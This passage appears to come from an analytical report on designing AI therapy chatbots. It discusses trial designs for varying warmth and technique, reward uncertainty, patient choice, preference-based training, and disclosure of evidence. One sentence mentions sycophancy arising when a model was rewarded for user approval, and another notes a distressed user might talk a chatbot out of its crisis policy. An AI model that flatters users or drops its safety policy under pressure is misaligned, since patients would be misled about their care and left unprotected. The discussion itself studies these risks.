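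This is good evidence that CBT's techniques add something beyond attention and encouragement, but much weaker evidence against the common-factors theory. The app had no therapist to bond with, and the people who only filled in questionnaires got no explanation of their distress and no plan, both of which Wampold considers essential. Part of each skill's estimated benefit may therefore come from having a convincing treatment.

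Furukawa and colleagues also think their results contradict the Dodo bird verdict, because different skills had different effects. For depression, the differences were small. Compared with waiting, the single skills had effects of 0.50 to 0.63, with margins of error of about 0.14. The evidence is stronger for insomnia, where only the groups that learned the sleep skill did better than the group that read health information. But the verdict is about whole therapies from different schools, and this trial compared parts of one therapy.

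### Crossing warmth with technique

Nobody has yet published a trial that varies an AI therapist's warmth and technique independently and measures patients' recovery. It would need four versions of one chatbot. If "low" means 1 unit of an ingredient and "high" means 4, the theories predict these benefits:

| Version | Common factors | Specific factors | Joint theory | Each helps independently (√*a* + √*t*) |
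|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low warmth, low technique | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| High warmth, low technique | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Low warmth, high technique | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| High warmth, high technique | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Under the joint theory, each ingredient has an average effect of 0.5. Researchers who looked only at averages could conclude that warmth and technique each help a little, when neither helps without the other. The trial therefore has to be large enough to detect an interaction between the two.

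RESiLIENT's planners wanted a 90% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which takes about 1,050 people in a two-by-two trial. Detecting an interaction of the same size, meaning that technique helps by 0.2 more when the chatbot is warm, takes four times as many:

*n* = 16 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 4,200

If a fifth of the participants drop out, the researchers must recruit about 5,250 people. To test DeRubeis and colleagues' claim that the answer depends on the disorder, they would need about 5,250 people with depression and another 5,250 with panic disorder.

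The versions low in technique would be the hardest to write. To be a fair test of Wampold's theory, they should give a believable explanation and plan but leave out the ingredient that, according to CBT, produces the benefit, such as facing the feared situation. Researchers could also make the explanation and plan a third component, which some versions include and others omit. This would double the number of versions without increasing the number of patients needed to estimate the average effects.

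Before looking at recovery, the researchers should check that the versions differ as intended. Patients should feel a stronger bond with the warm versions, and clinicians who don't know which version they are reading should find more technique in the technical ones. The main outcomes could be depression and everyday functioning at 26 weeks, because RESiLIENT's shared features helped at week 6 but not later. Someone independent of the chatbot should collect the answers, equally often in every group, because weekly PHQ-9 questionnaires and emails in RESiLIENT seemed to improve people's PHQ-9 scores more than their anxiety, sleep or wellbeing.

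All four versions should respond to a crisis in the same way, because the dispute gives no reason for them to differ. The RESiLIENT trial emailed people about professional help if, for two weeks running, they scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 and at least 2 on its question about suicidal thoughts. A trial of AI therapists could have a person phone patients the first time they score that high. An independent committee should compare the groups at fixed dates and stop any version whose patients are getting worse.

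Such a committee could still miss a rare harm. In RESiLIENT, 39 people (1%) had two warning scores in a row, which was too few to compare the groups. If one version doubled that rate, a trial with 1,300 people per version would miss the increase more than 40% of the time.

### Asking people who don't know either

A different way to avoid committing to one theory is to build a system that stays uncertain about its objective. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants. In their example, Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. She never thinks about lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight through lava. Theirs assumes that designers choose rewards that work well in the situations they had in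 mind:

probability of writing this reward, if *r* is what the designer wants ∝ e^(*β* × value under *r* of the behaviour it produces in training)

A larger *β* means more trust in the designer's skill. Because the training area has no lava, a designer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it could both have written Alice's reward. The reward therefore doesn't show how Alice feels about lava, so a robot that plans cautiously goes around it. A therapy chatbot could similarly infer that its reward for assigning homework wasn't meant for a patient whose father died that morning.

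A system can also ask its designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this approach and assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward. That assumption is reasonable when the question is whether to avoid lava. But someone who writes a CBT rubric may want patients to recover and still be wrong about what helps patients, and asking what the writer wants will not reveal the mistake.

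Assistance games have the same limitation. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes them as games in which a person and an assistant act together to maximise a shared reward that the assistant doesn't know at first. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version, in which the assistant sees only what the person does. The person in their model is informed, which suits disagreements about goals. The woman who panics on trains knows that she wants to visit her sister, and a chatbot can learn that by asking. But she doesn't know whether practice journeys or a trusted listener will get her there, and the experts can offer only their credences.

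*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an assistant helping a person who is still learning too. In each round the person suggests one of several options, the assistant chooses which to carry out, and only the person sees how well it went. The paper proves that copying the person's most frequent suggestion can fail permanently. If the person always suggests whatever has worked best so far, the two can settle on an inferior option and never try the better one again. A chatbot trained to do what therapists usually recommend could get stuck in the same way, because therapists would base their recommendations only on the results of what they already recommend.

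The remedy is for the assistant to keep trying every option, though less and less often, and to follow the person's most frequent choice the rest of the time. If the person usually picks the option with the best results so far, the pair will eventually settle on the best one. Among the assistants that Chan and colleagues trained, the most effective explored first, then watched how the person responded, then used what they had learned.

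They also found that people who choose badly alone can be the easiest to help. Someone who repeats an option after a success and switches after a failure never settles on one option. But each choice shows whether the last one succeeded, so an assistant can do as well as if it saw the results directly. When the experts don't know what works, a chatbot should therefore ask the woman what happened on Tuesday's train rather than which therapy she believes in, because the first answer is more informative. This is harder in practice than in the bandit model, where results arrive every round, because recovery can take months and differs between patients.

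The chatbot still has to act during those months. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) describes games in which a system will learn the true reward at some later time and can't learn more about it before then. A sensible chatbot would avoid steps that are hard to reverse. For example, it wouldn't persuade a patient that exposure is useless or let her come to depend on it, since either could undermine the treatment the trial eventually supports.

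### Consent, unlucky patients and new models

Manski argues that random assignment treats patients with the same problem equally beforehand, since everyone has the same chance of each treatment, though not afterwards. Some people will object that these patients deserve the same treatment. Societies already accept random selection for tax audits and jury service, and medical ethics permits random assignment in trials when nobody knows which treatment is better. There is arguably that much uncertainty about warmth and technique in depression, but less in OCD, where there is good evidence for exposure. Patients should still have to agree to take part, knowing that the versions differ.

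A company that gives everyone a single untested version is also experimenting on its users, and without a comparison group it will learn little from them.

Some patients in a trial will get the worse version, but the difference needn't be large. In the ten-unit model, one group could get 6 units on alliance and 4 on technique, and the other the reverse. Under either single-factor theory, the average benefit is 2.22, compared with 2.24 for an even split, so patients lose almost no benefit on average. However, the gap between the groups shrinks from 3.16 to 0.45, and detecting it takes about 50 times as many patients. Only a company with very many users could run a trial with such a small difference between groups.

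Speed is a more serious difficulty. Recruitment for RESiLIENT took 17 months, and its results came out 14 months after that. A chatbot company could recruit 5,250 people much faster, but a 26-week outcome still takes half a year to measure, and by then the model may be obsolete. Furukawa and colleagues recommend platform trials, which can add new treatments and drop old ones without starting again. A developer could also permanently randomise warmth and technique for 2% of users. With 100,000 new patients per model, that would be 2,000 people each time, enough to estimate the average effects and usually to detect a change of 0.2 standard deviations in one of them between models.

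The effects will probably change. A new model may already be so warm that more warmth does nothing, or good enough at exposure that technique matters more. Furukawa and colleagues say that their results may not apply to other apps, other countries or people with major depression.

Trial results can also fail to carry over when patients choose their own treatment. In an American preschool experiment, 67% of the children assigned to the programme later finished high school, compared with 49% of the others. Manski shows that if parents could choose, the rate would not have to fall between these figures. Without further assumptions, it could be anywhere from 16%, if every parent picked the worse option for their child, to 100%, if every parent picked the better one. A trial that assigns warmth at random therefore can't by itself predict how patients will do if the finished app lets them set it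 themselves.

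## Should the people being helped choose the theory?

If patients set a chatbot's warmth and technique, its developer would not have to choose between the experts. The argument for letting them is that people have authority over their own care and that they do better when they get the treatment they prefer. Either premise could be true without the other, so a patient might have the right to choose but not benefit from choosing.

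### Authority over what?

Medicine already leaves some decisions to patients. *Dual equipoise shared decision making* (Elwyn, Frosch and Rollnick, 2009) calls care "preference-sensitive" when the evidence doesn't show which treatment is better, so the best choice depends on how the patient values the risks and benefits. *Patient Choice in Depression* (McPherson, Wicks and Beresford, 2025) reports that NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for England, made patient choice a major principle of its 2022 depression guideline. For more severe depression, NICE's *Depression in adults* advises clinicians to support a patient's clear preference unless they doubt the treatment suits the current episode. Patients still choose from a list that a committee has put in order of recommended use.

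This principle fits disagreements about values better than disagreements about causes. The woman who panics on trains gets to decide whether she mainly wants to stop the attacks or to understand them, and how much fear she will accept along the way. But she could be wrong about whether practice journeys would stop the attacks, because that is a question of fact.

People's choices of treatment mix goals with guesses about causes. Svensson, Nilsson and colleagues (2021), in *Preferences for cognitive behavioural therapy and psychodynamic psychotherapy for panic disorder*, asked 109 patients to choose between the two therapies and explain why. Those who chose CBT wanted to reduce symptoms and solve present problems, while those who chose psychodynamic therapy wanted to look at the past and understand their symptoms. These reasons are partly goals, but the choice was most closely associated with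 how credible the patients found each treatment, which is a belief about what works.

### Does getting the preferred treatment help?

*Patient preference in psychological treatment and associations with self-reported outcome* reports a survey in England and Wales in which patients with unmet preferences were less likely to say that treatment had helped. However, patients whose treatment failed may be more likely to say they had wanted something else.

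*The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy* (Swift, Callahan and colleagues, 2018) pooled 53 studies with more than 16,000 clients. Clients who got their preferred treatment had outcomes 0.28 standard deviations better than those who didn't, and they dropped out less often.

The size of the benefit varied with study design, and Johnson, Radunz and colleagues (2025) explain why design matters in *The impact of patient choice on uptake, adherence, and outcomes*. In some studies, people who refuse random assignment get the treatment they want, and they may differ from those who accept it. In others, researchers ask about preferences and then assign treatments at random, so people who don't get the treatment they prefer may do worse because they are disappointed. In a doubly randomised trial, researchers first decide at random who gets to choose, then assign treatments at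 random to the rest. Only this design gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of choosing.

Johnson and colleagues excluded the studies that let people refuse random assignment. Two other teams also pooled randomised trials: Eigenhuis, van Buuren and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Patient Preference on Clinical Outcome, Satisfaction and Adherence*, and Windle, Tee and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Patient Treatment Preference With Dropout and Clinical Outcomes*. All four reviews found that preferences affect whether people stay in treatment, but they disagree about whether people get better:

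| Review | Benefit of preferred treatment, in standard deviations | Staying in treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Swift and colleagues | 0.28 | Odds of dropping out 1.79 times as high without it |
| Johnson and colleagues | 0.17, for depression | Odds of dropping out 1.46 times as high without it |
| Eigenhuis and colleagues | 0.06, not significant | Odds of adhering 1.55 times as high with it |
| Windle and colleagues | No significant benefit | Risk of dropping out 38% lower with it |

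If 20% of patients drop out of a treatment they prefer, odds 1.46 times as high mean that about 27% drop out of one they don't prefer, which is a useful difference. The evidence that choosing improves outcomes is much weaker. Johnson and colleagues found seven doubly randomised trials for depression, of which three showed a benefit from choosing and four did not. None of the three that measured anxiety showed a benefit.

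Many of these trials offered a choice between therapy and medication, which is not a choice between theories of therapy. *The Effect of Patient's Choice of Cognitive Behavioural or Psychodynamic Therapy* (Svensson, Nilsson and colleagues, 2021) came closer by randomly assigning 221 adults with panic disorder to choose between the two therapies, receive one at random, or wait. Those who chose did no better than those who received a therapy at random. Both therapies helped, and Lund University reported that 70% of patients were clearly better two years later. Panic eased more with cognitive behavioural therapy during treatment and more with psychodynamic therapy afterwards, so which therapy a developer judged better would have depended on whether they measured progress during treatment or after it.

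Getting a preferred treatment may improve a client's relationship with the therapist more than it improves symptoms. Windle and colleagues found that it was associated with a therapeutic alliance 0.48 standard deviations stronger. *Exploring the matching effect* (Falkenström, Igra and colleagues, 2025) followed 366 clients and found that the alliance usually strengthened when therapy moved closer to what the client had wanted, but the direct links with later symptoms were inconsistent.

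The trials are too imprecise to rule out that a better alliance improves outcomes. If the .28 correlation between alliance and outcome were entirely causal, a rise in alliance of 0.48 standard deviations would improve outcomes by about 0.13 standard deviations. Eigenhuis and colleagues' plausible range, from −0.03 to 0.15, includes both that figure and zero.

### A chatbot trained on patients' priorities

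Developers can also ask patients what to reward. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) surveyed 335 people who had had a mental health disorder in the past two years. Respondents ranked five criteria: empathy, active listening, support for self-motivated change, trust and rapport, and respect for the patient's autonomy. About 63% put empathy first, but they cared almost as much about the others, with average importance ratings ranging only from 4.16 to 4.35 out of 5. Respondents couldn't choose a technique such as exposure, because none was on the list.

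Patients took part in the training only through the survey. The researchers turned 150 of the questionnaires into profiles, and GPT-5 then role-played those patients. Mistral-7B, a small language model, wrote five replies to each of 2,379 posts from mental health forums on Reddit. The simulated patients ranked the replies on each criterion and on safety, which the researchers had added. The best and worst replies formed a pair.

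The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts a model so that the better reply in each pair becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Beikzadeh and colleagues used a multi-objective version called MODPO. In the simplest setup, they trained on pairs ranked for empathy and used a reward model to score safety. Training pushed harder towards the more empathetic reply when it was also the safer one, and less hard when it was less safe.

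Other simulated patients then compared the models' replies to 600 new posts, two at a time:

| Training | Comparisons won on empathy | Comparisons won on safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| MODPO on empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |
| One loss combining both goals | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Two separately trained models, merged | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Imitating the most empathetic replies | 20.9% | 44.8% |

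These figures are relative, so a model that wins 62.6% of safety comparisons could still give unsafe replies.

A later version used all five of the patients' criteria plus safety. It won 74.1% of comparisons on overall preference, against 56.9% for a model trained on safety and general rules of good conversation, such as being truthful and clear. But its advantage in safety over the untrained model was no longer statistically significant. Beikzadeh and colleagues say this is because adding criteria reduced how strongly the training optimized for each one.

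They also argue that safety must be a hard constraint, and that including it in the reward prevents a model from sacrificing safety to please patients. A weighted sum can't guarantee that. With equal weights, a reply that scores 0.9 for empathy and 0.3 for safety gets 0.6, which beats the 0.55 for a reply that scores 0.5 for empathy and 0.6 for safety. A hard constraint would reject the unsafe reply before comparing anything else.

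Six licensed clinicians compared replies from the later version and the untrained model to 100 of the posts. On the posts where the clinicians weren't tied, their majority preferred the later version about 70% of the time, while the simulated patients preferred it every time. The patients GPT-5 simulated therefore seem easier to please than clinicians. People recruited online also compared the two models' replies, with results consistent with the clinicians', but nobody measured whether the chatbot makes anyone better.

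The method also pools 50 simulated patients' votes into each pair, so it produces one chatbot for everybody. Someone who ranked autonomy first still gets the chatbot the majority wanted. The premise about authority supports letting her choose for herself rather than giving her one vote among many. Any reward based on what patients like also risks the sycophancy that followed when OpenAI rewarded users' approval.

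### Telling patients about the dispute

Patients can't choose sensibly between approaches nobody has described to them, and the description can change their minds. *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions* (Blease and Kelley, 2018) reports an experiment with 507 American adults who had never had psychotherapy. All of them read about a depressed person whose doctor recommends CBT. One group also read a standard account of CBT's techniques, another read a shorter account plus a description of common factors, and a third read no explanation.

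They then ranked five possible reasons for the treatment's success. People who read the common-factors account ranked empathy 0.66 standard deviations higher, and CBT's techniques 0.62 lower, than people who read the standard account. People who read no explanation answered much like those who read the standard one. Overall, people ranked the expectation of improvement last, although Wampold counts it as one of the three pathways to benefit.

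The accounts also affected willingness to have CBT. After the standard account, 89% would have it if their doctor recommended it, compared with 82% after the common-factors account and 78% after no explanation. So mentioning common factors may put some people off, but apparently no more than giving no explanation does. The 7-point gap between the two accounts was barely significant and might be due to the shorter description of technique.

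Neither account explained how uncertain the evidence is, because Blease and Kelley worried that too many qualifications would confuse people. Their experiment therefore can't show how patients would react to hearing that experts disagree.

To choose an approach, a patient needs to know that researchers disagree about why therapy works. An AI therapist should tell her this, along with which approach its developer trained it to follow and whether anyone has tested it on problems like hers. This disclosure could do harm if Wampold's theory is right, because hope would then depend on an explanation that the patient believes. But a chatbot can express confidence in a treatment while admitting uncertainty about how it works. For example, it could say, "Practice journeys help many people with panic, though researchers disagree about why," which still gives her a reason to try one.

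That sentence describes a treatment, not the chatbot delivering it. Pooled trials of CBT chatbots found almost no benefit for anxiety, so a truthful disclosure might lower a patient's hopes. Hiding the evidence to protect those hopes would undermine the premise about authority, because she would be choosing without facts that matter to her. Developers could measure any harm from disclosure by randomly varying what patients are told, then comparing their expectations in the first week and their symptoms six months later.

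### When a preference is a poor guide

The woman who panics on trains may well prefer a chatbot that never mentions trains. Avoiding them is part of her problem, so her preference partly reflects the disorder. Exposure is frightening at first and helps later, so it is easy to reject on the first day.

People may not need to want exposure therapy to benefit from it. Johnson and colleagues describe a small trial in which 80 people with OCD added either exposure therapy or an antipsychotic drug to their antidepressants. Getting their preferred treatment helped people who received the drug but made no difference to those who received exposure therapy.

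She can still refuse exposure, as she could refuse surgery. The chatbot should explain what she would be giving up, and should not present comforting conversation as equally likely to stop the attacks. It could also tell her about psychodynamic therapy, which helped patients in Svensson and colleagues' trial.

What people choose can also depend on when they are asked. The man who fears he hit a cyclist would choose reassurance whenever the fear struck, but on a calm afternoon he might ask the chatbot not to give it. A chatbot could let him set that rule in advance and follow it the next time he asks for reassurance, as long as he could cancel it on another calm day.

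A person in a suicidal crisis may be unable to weigh the options, and some choices can't be undone. Someone who has turned off "clinical-sounding messages" hasn't agreed to a chatbot that ignores a suicide plan.

### A chatbot that patients can steer

The closest evidence on letting people steer their own treatment comes from online CBT. In *Free choice of treatment content, support on demand and supervision* (2023), Andersson, Käll and colleagues gave 197 adults with depression a course drawn from 15 modules. People who picked their own modules did slightly better than people whose clinicians picked for them, by 0.26 standard deviations. But every module was CBT, so they were choosing within one theory. The trial also compared scheduled support with support that patients had to ask for, and more people dropped out when they had to ask. Patients may be good at choosing exercises and still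 need someone to check on them.

*Transdiagnostic and tailored internet intervention to improve mental health among university students* describes a course in which the student sets the goal and the designers choose the main technique. Everyone takes three fixed modules and chooses three more from a menu of eight. Students also choose whether to focus on depression or anxiety, and the course then supplies behavioural activation for depression or exposure for anxiety. *Personalized Transdiagnostic Cognitive Behavior Therapy With Midtreatment Stepped Care* describes a similar course that adjusts the therapist's support according to early signs of how the student is doing.

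In the ten-unit model, suppose one of the single-factor theories is true and patients choose between a chatbot that puts all ten units into alliance and one that puts them all into technique. Those who choose correctly get a benefit of 3.16 and the others get 0. A fixed chatbot with an even split gives everyone 2.24, so letting patients choose does better on average only if more than 71% of them choose correctly. If each chatbot instead puts 7 units into one ingredient and 3 into the other, the threshold falls to 55%. Under the joint theory, all of these uneven splits are worse than the even split.

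Patients could beat those thresholds if different things help different people and each patient knows something about her own case. If one theory is true for everyone, patients would be guessing at a question that experts haven't answered. The calculation leaves out any benefit of having a choice, such as a lower dropout rate.

Steering also doesn't relieve the developer of specifying rewards. Each setting needs one, and people who never touch the controls get whatever default the developer picked. But some decisions are better suited to patients than others:

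| Decision | Who should make it |
|---|---|
| The goal of treatment | The patient |
| Tone, pace and order of topics | The patient, who can change them at any time |
| The approach, where evidence doesn't separate the options | The patient, after hearing about the dispute |
| The approach, where evidence favours one option | The patient, after hearing a clear recommendation |
| What the chatbot states about its evidence, and that it is an AI | Fixed |
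| Responses to suicide risk, abuse or a medical emergency | Fixed |
| Checking whether the patient is getting worse | Fixed, though she can decline to answer |

Experts may still disagree about a response that developers have fixed in advance. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed most about some of the most dangerous conversations, so developers would still have to choose a crisis policy, test it and revise it. They should do this outside the conversation, so that a distressed user can't talk the chatbot out of the policy.

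Patients who choose different settings may differ in other ways, so comparing their outcomes won't show which setting works best. A developer could instead run a doubly randomised trial, deciding at random which patients choose their own settings and assigning settings at random to the rest. This would test both which setting works best and whether choosing helps.
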